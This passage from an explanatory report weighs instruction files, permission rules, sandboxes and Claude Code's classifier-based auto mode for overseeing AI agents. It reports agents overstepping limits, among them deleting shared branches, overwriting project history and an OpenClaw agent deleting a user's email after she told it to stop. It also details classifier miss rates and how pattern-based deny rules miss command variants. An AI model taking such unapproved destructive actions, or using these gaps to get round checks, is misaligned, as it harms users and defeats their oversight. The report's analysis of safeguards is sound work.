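| Gloaguen and colleagues, 138 tasks in lesser-known projects | a model | down 2% | up 23% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, the same 138 tasks | the developers | up 2.4% | up about 19% |
| Khatri, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15 tasks | the developers | 53.3% without, 55.6% with | no clear change in time |
| Khatri, GPT-5.5, 17 tasks | the developers | 58.8% without, 56.9% with | no clear change in time |

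None of these changes in success is statistically significant. Khatri's test was so small that it would have missed even a 30-point improvement almost half the time. The evidence on cost also conflicts. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Lulla and colleagues that associated an AGENTS.md file with 29% less running time and 17% fewer tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

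The agents in Gloaguen and colleagues' test did use the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never when the file didn't. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains the higher cost. But descriptions of the project's layout didn't help them find the right code sooner. Khatri looked at attempts that narrowly failed and found that the agents mostly lacked programming skill, which no description of the project could supply.

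In Khatri's study, one line in the instruction file did seem to help, a warning that the project's full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and the average task took 34 minutes instead of 45. These averages come from only five tasks, but the warning plausibly explains the difference, and including it fits Gloaguen and colleagues' advice to write down only what the agent can't find elsewhere in the project.

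A 20% increase in running cost is small compared with the cost of a programmer's time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the developers' files raised the cost of a task from $1.15 to $1.30. At $60 an hour, 15 cents buys nine seconds of a programmer's time, so a file covers the difference if it prevents one ten-minute correction in 67 tasks. Hidden tests don't measure these corrections because they only check whether the code works, and working code can still use American spelling or change the billing folder against instructions. How often agents follow constraints is therefore a more useful measure than whether their code passes the tests.

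### How often agents follow one rule

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the instruction files of 86 programming tasks. The rule required a short marker comment in every function the agent added or changed. They tried four wordings of the rule and counted a session as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
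|---|---|---|
| Add the comment to every function you add or change | 78% | 72% |
| The same, with a reason | 77% | 49% |
| If you add or change a function, add the comment | 64% | 36% |
| Never add or change a function without the comment | 71% | 17% |

The rule in the last row is a requirement phrased as a double negative, so the row doesn't show that agents ignore prohibitions. An agent can follow a prohibition, such as the rule about the billing folder, just by leaving something alone. The table shows that rewriting a sentence, which takes a minute, can matter more than adding several new ones, and that the best wording for one model may not be the best for another.

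*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) provides better evidence on restraint. It tested four agents on the rules that open-source projects set for AI-written code. The agents sometimes followed rules that added a step, such as disclosing that an AI had written the code, but never followed rules that required them to refuse the task or hand it off. They usually hadn't seen the rule, because they opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. But when the prompt quoted a rule banning AI-written code, three of the four agents still never refused, and the fourth refused 10% of the time. These rules conflicted with the user's request, which makes them harder for an agent to follow than a rule against touching a folder it doesn't need.

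Voria and colleagues checked 2,053 instructions against code that agents had written in real projects. On average, agents followed an instruction 60% of the time. They always followed 54% of the instructions and never followed 37%. These figures are rough, because half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits and about three in ten of the checking programs were faulty. But even with at least five relevant commits, most instructions were either always or never followed. So a developer could learn a lot by checking a new instruction a few times, and could rewrite it if the agent ignores it.

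### How many rules a model can follow at once

The files in Voria and colleagues' study averaged 24 instructions. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked models to write short essays following 10 to 160 rules, such as words to include or avoid, and counted the essays that broke none.

| Rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Implied compliance per rule, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 92% | 99.4% |
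| 20 | 75% | 83% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 24% | 31% | 96.5% |
| 80 | 0% | 2% | – |

The last column assumes that the model follows each rule independently with the same probability p. The chance of following all N rules is then p^N, so p is the Nth root of the share of perfect essays. Most of the collapse comes from this multiplication. With 40 rules, a model that follows each one 96.5% of the time still breaks an average of 1.4 per essay. But p also falls as rules are added. If it had stayed at 96.5%, about nine of Sonnet's 160 essays with 80 rules would have been perfect, but none were.

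*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found the same pattern with earlier models, which followed most instructions individually but increasingly failed to follow all of them. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a 2025 test in which the best of 20 models followed 68% of 500 simple instructions. The strongest current models can probably handle more rules.

McMillan's result seems to contradict this, but both can be true. In 1,650 Claude Code sessions, lengthening the file from 25 to 500 lines had no detectable effect on whether the agent followed one particular rule. However, the experiment had only a 70% chance of detecting a ten-point effect, and in Eliav's test, compliance per rule fell by about three points between 10 and 40 rules. A longer file barely affects compliance with any single rule, but the chance that the agent breaks at least one rises quickly.

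Adding rules can also lead to more violations of the existing ones. In Eliav's test, going from 20 rules to 40 caused about 0.4 extra violations of the original 20 per essay. By the criterion given earlier, the new rules are worth having only if they prevent more harm than those violations cause. The effect should be smaller in a coding project, where many instructions apply only to certain tasks.

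Developers can also enforce a rule with software, such as a program that rejects any change to the billing folder. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites ContextCov, a tool that turns AGENTS.md rules into automatic checks. Compliance was 88% with the checks and 67% with the rules only in the prompt. However, in the sample that Voria and colleagues reviewed by hand, only 28% of the instructions were explicit, called for a concrete action and left evidence in the files. "Run the tests" fails the last condition, because the finished code looks the same whether or not the agent ran them.

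### Briefing a colleague and briefing an AI

In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals who were very experienced with AI tools to describe a project lasting several months, once for a new colleague and once for an AI. Descriptions for the AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for the colleague. Participants gave the colleague a goal and reasons to care about it. They told the AI what to produce, where to look for information and when to stop and report, because they expected it to take instructions literally and carry on in the wrong direction.

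The study can't show whether briefing an AI takes twice as long as briefing a colleague, because participants had 20 minutes for each version and may have written the AI's version faster. Some took care not to overload a colleague, and shortening a text takes time. At the AI version's pace of 17 words a minute, the extra 171 words would take about ten minutes. That is negligible for a project of several months, but more than twice the four minutes that the manager spends on a meeting request. The extra words may not have been necessary, since nobody ran the briefs and the participants had formed their habits with models that are now old.

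The check-ins could take much longer than writing the extra words. One designer told the AI to report every day. If reading and answering a report takes five minutes, 60 working days of reports take five hours, or 30 times as long as the writing.

A typical Claude Code instruction file would take about 28 minutes to write at the same pace of 17 words a minute. Five later edits at an assumed ten minutes each bring the total to about 78 minutes. If the file spares a developer one minute of repeating instructions per session, it saves as much time as it took after about 80 sessions, which a team that starts ten a day would reach in eight working days. Unlike XCON's rules, most instruction files take little enough time to be worth writing even if the agent follows only some of them.

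### The dispute over detailed specifications

Programmers disagree more about the specification for a single task, which can run to several pages. Some see it as a relic of the time when code took much more work to write, and would rather give the agent a rough goal and correct the result. O'Reilly's article on the subject argues that vagueness does more harm now that code is quick to produce, because an agent can build a plausible system before anyone has agreed on what it should do. It suggests that total effort is lowest with something between a one-line prompt and a full formal specification. The right amount of detail depends on the work. Exploratory research needs less, while a routine data conversion needs more, since tests can check it repeatedly with little effort.

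The article also argues that agents reduce the work of producing specifications. It suggests that one agent draft the smallest specification that would be safe to build from, including its assumptions and open questions. Another agent then looks for contradictions and for ways to satisfy the text while missing its purpose, and a person judges the result. The advice is reasonable, but the article gives no measurements of the time saved or the quality of the drafts.

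The closest evidence comes from Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that agents did significantly worse with model-written instruction files than with the developers' own. Files from stronger models were no better overall. But a single command had generated those files, nobody had reviewed them, and most of them described code that the agent could read for itself. A draft that a second agent and a person have criticized might do better. Having agents write the draft saves typing, but someone still has to supply the facts that aren't written down anywhere, such as that the billing folder is off limits because of an audit.

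Upkeep could also become harder when long documents are easy to draft. O'Reilly's article recommends deleting the detailed plan once the code exists and keeping only what the code can't express, such as business reasons and safety limits. Otherwise an agent may try to follow both the plan and the code that replaced it. Developers rarely delete anything from their instruction files, and they can't count on agents to do it unasked. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' 732 runs, no agent corrected the outdated line, even when it had noticed other parts of the file that were out of date.

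## Programmers who approve nearly every request from a coding agent

Claude Code enforces permission rules itself, so unlike the lines in an instruction file, they don't depend on the model following them. If no rule decides whether an action is allowed, Claude Code can stop and ask the user. A typical prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows a command such as `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, and offers "Yes", "Yes, and don't ask again" or "No".

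Answering an approval prompt takes a few seconds, but a long session can produce hundreds of them. Programmers can reduce that number in several ways, which differ in how much work they take and how much protection they remove.

### Five ways to control the same agent

In manual mode, Claude Code reads project files freely but asks before most edits, network requests and shell commands. A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system, and it can do almost anything the user could do.

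Users can also write standing rules:

```
allow: Bash(npm test *)
ask:   Bash(git push *)
deny:  Bash(rm *)
```

Bash is the tool that runs shell commands, and the star stands for any text. These rules let the agent run tests, require it to ask before uploading code, and forbid it from deleting files with `rm`. Deny rules take priority over ask rules, and ask rules over allow rules, however specific each one is. A rule that denies all use of Amazon's cloud tool therefore also blocks a harmless request to list some files, even if another rule allows it, which Battigalli and Maggi would call rigidity.

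The rules match the text of a command, and most commands can be written in several ways. `git -C . push` uploads code just as `git push` does, but the ask rule above doesn't catch it. The user gets an unnecessary prompt when an allow rule misses a variant, and loses protection without noticing when a deny rule misses one.

Many limits can't be written as patterns. For example, no pattern can express "never commit secrets", because the software would have to examine what the files contain. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared security rules in CLAUDE.md files with Claude Code's built-in controls. An automatic labelling program found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules. Human annotators confirmed only about a third of such matches in a sample, so the true share is probably nearer 6%.

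A sandbox avoids this problem by limiting what a command can reach, however it is worded. In the approach described in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), users list the folders and servers the agent may use, and the operating system blocks the rest. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic reported that this reduced prompts by 84%. Linux users may first have to install two supporting packages. Upkeep takes more work, since Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that each new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. The sandbox also does little to protect files inside the folders the agent may change.

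Users can avoid this work by starting Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Deny rules still apply, but almost everything else runs without approval.

The newest choice is auto mode, in which a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a compromise between constant prompts and no checks. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, and has since extended that default to interactive sessions on every plan.

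| Choice | Setup and upkeep | Cost of each action | Where losses come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | none | the user's attention | requests that the user approves without understanding them |
| Allow and deny rules | users or administrators write patterns | none if a rule matches | patterns that allow too much or miss variants |
| Sandbox | users or administrators list folders and servers | none inside the boundary | damage inside the boundary, or a badly drawn one |
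| Skipping checks | none | none | any mistake the agent makes |
| Auto mode | Anthropic writes most of the rules, and users describe the services they trust | a short delay and some computing, which is free on individual and team plans | dangerous actions that the classifier allows |

A programmer who skips checks saves their own time, but colleagues and customers share the risk. In Anthropic's log of incidents among its own staff, one agent deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction, and another tried to alter a live database.

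### What people do with the prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure was 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts to edit.

The 97% doesn't prove that people approve without reading. If nearly all requests are harmless, a careful user will approve nearly all of them, just as a manager may keep most permissions in an access review because the staff need them. Rejecting a plan also differs from refusing a command, because a user may reject a safe plan when they would rather solve the problem another way.

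Still, plans are easier to judge. A plan explains in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and one decision covers many actions. Most approval prompts show only a raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies as the least informative kind. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever the file setup.py contains, and the prompt doesn't show that. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives this example. It examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had told them too little. (Some reports had both problems.)

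Programmers also report approval fatigue, the decline in attention when people must approve many requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approving requests defeated the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". The survey probably overstates how carefully people read requests, since few like to admit that they don't read security warnings. However, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

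As users gain experience, they tend to stop approving each step and instead watch the agent work, intervening if something goes wrong. According to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study, new users let everything run automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same period, the share of work steps at which users interrupt the agent rises from about 5% to 9%. Intervening after a mistake works for a bad edit, which users can reverse, but not for a deleted database.

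### Rules that allow almost anything

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any command for an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever code it receives. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one if these are shares of all users, but just under half did if they are shares of the rule writers.

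An agent might analyse sales data by writing short Python programs, each slightly different. A rule that allows one program won't match the next, so the programmer keeps getting approval prompts. The rule `Bash(python *)` allows them all, takes a few seconds to write and needs no upkeep, but it also lets the agent run a Python program that deletes the sales data or uploads it to a stranger's server. A safer rule would have to allow only harmless Python programs, and no pattern can distinguish those from harmful ones.

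In the payback formula, these users have cut the writing time W and the checking time c to almost nothing and accepted a larger expected loss e. They may have understood the risk and still chosen a broad rule, because it took seconds to write and they couldn't write a narrower one.

Other users turn permission checks off, and a quarter of interactive sessions start this way. Anthropic also says that 62% of users have either turned the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure is harder to interpret because it counts someone who stopped the prompts only for `npm test` together with someone who stopped all of them.

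Some people do want to decide each case. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22.4% refused to give blanket permission. In another experiment, people outside software could set standing rules, and they chose "ask" for most of the rules.

### How the classifier decides

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the project folder without review, because programmers can usually undo those edits. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere go to the classifier unless a narrow allow rule covers them. The classifier receives the user's requests and the agent's next action, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

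The classifier checks each action in up to two passes. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the answer is no, the classifier reasons through the case in a second pass. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its task.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreach missed |
|---|---|---|
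| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

If the classifier reviewed 100 harmless actions a day, the first pass alone would block eight or nine of them. Both passes together would block one every two or three days. But they would miss about one case of overreach in six, compared with one in 15 for the first pass alone. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for both passes could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

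In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "clean up the PR". A PR, or pull request, is a proposed set of changes to shared code, and the agent tried to tidy it by overwriting the project's history. The user hadn't said whether cleaning up included that, so the classifier had to guess, as the agent had. Specification hazard affects the reviewer as well as the agent. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

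### Testing people against the classifier

For its August 2026 comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

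| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as we would expect from approval fatigue. Part of the drop could have another cause, since people who hurry may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to present each dangerous command.

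However, fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Showing people fewer prompts would help less than the term "approval fatigue" suggests, unless the prompts also became easier to understand. Having a person check the commands that the classifier allows would not help much either, because the testers had stopped only six of those 116 commands.

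The 13.6% is probably too low for programmers at work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Refusing a command could also have delayed a task they were being paid to finish. Anthropic sells the product and designed the classifier to block much the same sort of dangerous commands. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands. A reviewer who refused every request would have scored 100%, so the 89% is meaningful only alongside the low false-alarm rate in Anthropic's earlier test.

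Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that these problems probably don't explain all of it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation. In outside tests, firms working with Anthropic found that auto mode stopped most attacks. But besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an academic study in which auto mode missed many risky actions after ambiguous requests.

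### Whether the prompts are worth answering

A programmer who answers 100 prompts a day, at ten seconds each, spends about 64 hours on them over 230 working days. If the prompts prevent 13.6% of the losses from dangerous actions, they save time only when those losses would otherwise exceed 470 hours a year, or nearly 12 working weeks. At the 5% rate that testers reached after 50 prompts, the threshold is 1,280 hours. If programmers stopped half of the dangerous commands in their own projects, the threshold would be 128 hours, which is still more than three working weeks.

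On these assumptions, many people who stopped answering prompts made a reasonable choice, at least for tasks where the agent couldn't reach anything valuable. But auto mode takes almost none of the user's time, so it can be worth using even if dangerous actions are rare.

The calculation uses an average, which hides the worst cases, as it did with the manager's scheduling agent. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. A programmer who reads every command properly would lose protection by switching to a classifier that misses some commands it should block.

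### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. It had a model grade any harm from 0 to 10, with deleting rows from a live database scoring 7. Harm of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

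These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Manual approval would then look slightly safer. The result would reverse in this way only if auto mode sessions were flagged more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, and Anthropic doesn't report how often each kind was flagged.

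Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval for dangerous work. In *Running auto mode in production*, a set of Anthropic customer stories, Vorwerck (2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Manual sessions may therefore have given agents more opportunities to do serious harm, such as deleting a live database. This means the real sessions support the experiment only weakly, although they are evidence against the idea that removing the prompts made serious harm much more common.

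Self-selection also affects the productivity figures. Among companies on team and enterprise plans that adopted auto mode, its users shipped about 25% more pull requests. Auto mode probably caused some of the increase, since Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. But programmers who already delegated a lot had the most to gain from auto mode and may have been quicker to adopt it. More pull requests also mean more code to review, and Anthropic doesn't say how long the review takes.

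### The rules that remain

Auto mode still depends on written rules, but Anthropic writes most of them. Its engineering article mentions more than 20 built-in rules for what to block. The current documentation lists more than 40 kinds of blocked action, from overwriting shared history to disabling a security test. The list needs continual additions, as XCON's rules did at DEC, but Anthropic can make them for all its users.

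Users mostly have to describe which servers and services they trust. By default, the classifier trusts only the working folder and the online copies of the project connected when the session began, so it may block an upload to the company's own storage. Anthropic tells users to write the description in plain prose, as they would for a new engineer, and Claude Code can draft it from the project's files and the commands in recent sessions. A company that changes its storage provider still has to update the description, but it doesn't have to work out every form an upload command might take.

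That saves work for companies that used to maintain lists of approved commands. Vorwerck quotes a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who found maintaining such a list by hand tedious, partly because the list kept blocking commands that combined several steps.

Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as `Bash(python *)`, and restores them when the user leaves it. Narrow allow rules such as `Bash(npm test)` stay in force, as do ask and deny rules. Users can also describe in prose actions that the classifier should always block, even if the user asks for them. A limit stated only in conversation, such as "don't push", is less reliable. The classifier applies it at first, but Claude Code may drop the message when it shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold, but a deny rule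 can miss an unusual form of the command, so the strictest limits also need a sandbox.

The customers in Vorwerck's article keep few rules of their own. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. The Garner Health manager doesn't let auto mode approve emails or Slack messages to other people, and one Nuro engineer returns to manual approval when Claude comments on a colleague's code. These rules cover actions that are hard to undo, like the scheduling manager's rule against telling one client about another's meeting. They are also short, and they need little upkeep because the reasons for them seldom change.

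## Standing rules for a personal assistant, tested against approval prompts

Software engineers can forbid a command by name, but most people who give an agent access to their email just tell it in the chat what not to do. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, did this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw as most useful when it has complete access to its user's digital life.

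The agent was already archiving old mail from some of Yue's accounts when she asked it to look at another inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (Tom's Hardware, *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*). It started deleting messages anyway. Yue told it to stop twice, in different words, but it continued until she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and killed the processes.

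Reports differ on how much email she lost. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says she lost hundreds of emails. A conference speaker quoted in Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026) said she lost her entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent attempted to delete emails. Almost everything known about the case comes from Yue's posts, which included screenshots.

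Yue had tested the same workflow for weeks on a small "toy" inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and every email the agent reads counts towards the limit. OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains that when a conversation nears that limit, the software replaces the older messages with a summary and keeps the recent ones. Yue concluded that the summary had left out her instruction, but she wasn't certain. She had earlier deleted the lines in the agent's files that told it to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one.

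### How a summary loses a rule

Her diagnosis is plausible, because researchers have reproduced the failure. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent running a small open model review an inbox under almost the same instruction. After compaction, a scripted message told the agent to continue but didn't authorize any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted mail afterwards in 30 of them.

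| Instruction after compaction | Sessions | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the summary | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Missing from the summary | 75 | 28 (37%) |

Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the 30 sessions to 13, which is still a lot. In one session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them. If summaries often made this change, the agent would often have had a new goal that conflicted with the repeated rule.

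This problem can't show up in a toy inbox that never fills the model's memory. In another test by Wang and colleagues, summaries of short conversations kept about 90% of such constraints, and the share fell as the conversations got longer. Across all their main tests, summaries of full-length conversations kept 17% on average.

Stronger models lose rules too. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave leading models long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary dropped about one of the three rules, and about two were gone by the tenth. In real sessions with programmers, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. The agent can reread its files to find out what it is building, but a rule that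 someone typed into the chat may exist nowhere else.

A constraint stated in conversation therefore takes seconds to write but may need repeating, and the user can't easily tell when. Wang and colleagues built a program that does the repeating by copying constraints out of the conversation and adding them back after each summary. It preserved over 90% of them, and models then complied with them on 93 to 96% of test questions. OpenClaw has a memory file that survives compaction, and after the incident the agent wrote Yue's rule into it. But a rule in that file is still text that the model may not follow, like a line in a coding agent's instruction file.

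### What would have stopped the agent

OpenClaw's security documentation calls instructions in the prompt "soft guidance only" and says enforcement comes from other controls, such as approval prompts and limits on which tools the agent can use. These controls require some setup. By default, an agent with a single trusted user can run commands on the computer without approval.

Under the stricter controls described in OpenClaw's *Policy as code*, no other setting can restore a tool the user has denied. An approval covers one exact command, and changing the command afterwards cancels the approval. But the controls identify tools by name, not by effect, so an agent without a file-editing tool can still change files with a shell command. Blocking the mail tool would also have been too broad for Yue, who wanted the agent to archive mail in some accounts and only make suggestions in another.

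A software rule that required approval for each deletion would probably have been enough. The first prompt would have shown her that the agent was trying to delete mail when she had asked for suggestions. But if she had then wanted 300 messages deleted, answering 300 prompts at nine seconds each would have taken 45 minutes. Approving one list of messages would have been much quicker.

### A simulated day with an assistant

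Rules like this depend on what people choose and how they answer the prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested both on 113 US residents who worked outside the software industry. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, an airport trip and some tidying up afterwards. The study averaged about 11 minutes, including questions before and after the simulated day.

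The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach:

- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading the user's bank transactions
- reading the user's private messages

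Some participants had to approve or deny all 18 actions. For others, a language model had reviewed each action in advance and either allowed it or referred it to the participant. It referred ten, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group set four standing rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They could set each rule to "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never". Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside these categories and ran without approval.

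| | Approve everything | Model review | Four standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who set their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who were asked to approve every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those with model review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead in every group, so the other two designs didn't block more overreach simply by blocking everything.

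The rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% but didn't reliably save time within the session. After adjustment, using the rules was 12.9 seconds faster than approving everything, with an interval from 46.3 seconds faster to 20.6 seconds slower.

### Most of the rules said "ask"

The 35 people in the third group set 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask me first", 16 were "never" and 10 were "do it automatically". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories. An "ask" rule leaves the decision for later, so most of the decisions came back as prompts.

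The group's 35 people each faced seven cases of overreach, 245 in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "do it automatically" rules let 15 through. The remaining 199 triggered prompts, and people approved 133 of them, or two thirds. Of the 148 cases that went ahead, nine in ten had a person's explicit approval.

| Share of prompts approved | Approve everything | Model review | Four standing rules |
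|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Public post about travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

People with standing rules approved every kind of overreach more often than people who were asked to approve each action. This may be partly because those who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so the remaining prompts went to people more inclined to say yes. That can't be the whole explanation, because even when we count the cases that "never" rules blocked, 60% of the 245 cases in the standing-rules group went ahead, compared with 40% in the other group.

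Approval fatigue doesn't explain it either, because this group saw fewer prompts than the people who approved everything. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the dangerous cases. The experiment can't test this, although people in all three groups reported feeling about equally in control.

In the model-review group, the reviewer removed eight harmless prompts and correctly sent all seven cases of overreach to people, who still approved 46% of them. A reviewer that could refuse actions, as Claude Code's can, might have blocked all seven. But if it had refused everything this reviewer sent to people, it would also have blocked three of the 11 necessary actions.

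Clearer prompts may help more than fewer prompts. People who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, far more than the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped. The two sets of actions aren't comparable, but the first group's prompts named the amount, recipient or data in plain language, while the testers had to judge raw commands.

### Why people didn't decide in advance

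Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. A "never" rule for spending would have stopped the lounge pass but also the ride to the airport, which Battigalli and Maggi would call rigidity. "Do it automatically" would have allowed both, which they would call discretion. In all, the "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions.

Before the simulated day, everyone had also answered questions about two examples in each category. People in the standing-rules group gave different answers to the two examples in 66 cases, and in 53 of those they set an "ask" rule. That seems like the only reasonable choice when one rule had to cover both examples.

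But broad categories are only part of the explanation. In 22 cases, a person had answered both examples with "never" or both with "do it automatically". People chose the matching rule in only half of these cases, and chose "ask" in ten. Even for private information, where the assistant overreached in both of its attempts, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" and only ten chose "never".

If everyone had chosen "never" for private information, the group would have blocked 54% of all overreach instead of 40%, without losing any necessary action, and would have seen 46 fewer prompts. But the participants couldn't have known this, and someone may well want the assistant to read their bank transactions another day to help with a budget.

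People sometimes approved the kind of action they had earlier ruled out. In 56 cases, someone had said "never" to an example, set an "ask" rule, and then got a prompt about a matching action. They approved 24 of these. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds, such as seeing that the price was only $12. Still, the rules had no clear advantage in matching what people said they wanted. Decisions under the rules agreed with people's earlier answers 3.3 points less often than decisions under model review, with an interval from 10.8 points less to 4.2 points more.

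More specific rules could settle more decisions. Three of the necessary actions were messages to a dinner host, a roommate and a colleague, all of whom the user knew. Under an "ask" rule, those prompts take about 27 seconds a day. If the user spent a minute writing a rule that allowed messages to these three people, it would save that minute back in just over two days with similar traffic. The assistant would still ask before posting publicly. But the user would have to keep the list of people current, which could easily take more time than the rule saves if most messages went to someone new.

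Yan suggests that software could propose such rules after several similar approvals, and could show people examples of the prompts an "ask" rule will produce before they choose it. For actions that are easy to reverse, the assistant could act after a short countdown during which the user can cancel. None of these would have taken the participants much time, but the experiment didn't test them.

### When the set-up time is repaid

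Yan expects the saving in prompts to build up over repeated days but doesn't estimate how fast. The published timings allow a rough calculation of how long the rules took to set. The 35 people with standing rules spent an average of 128.8 seconds each. They spent 3,415 seconds in total answering prompts, or 97.6 seconds each. The other 31.2 seconds per person must have gone on setting the four rules, at about eight seconds a rule.

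On later days they would need only the 97.6 seconds, compared with 142.1 for people who approve everything:

payback in days = 31.2 / (142.1 − 97.6) ≈ 0.7

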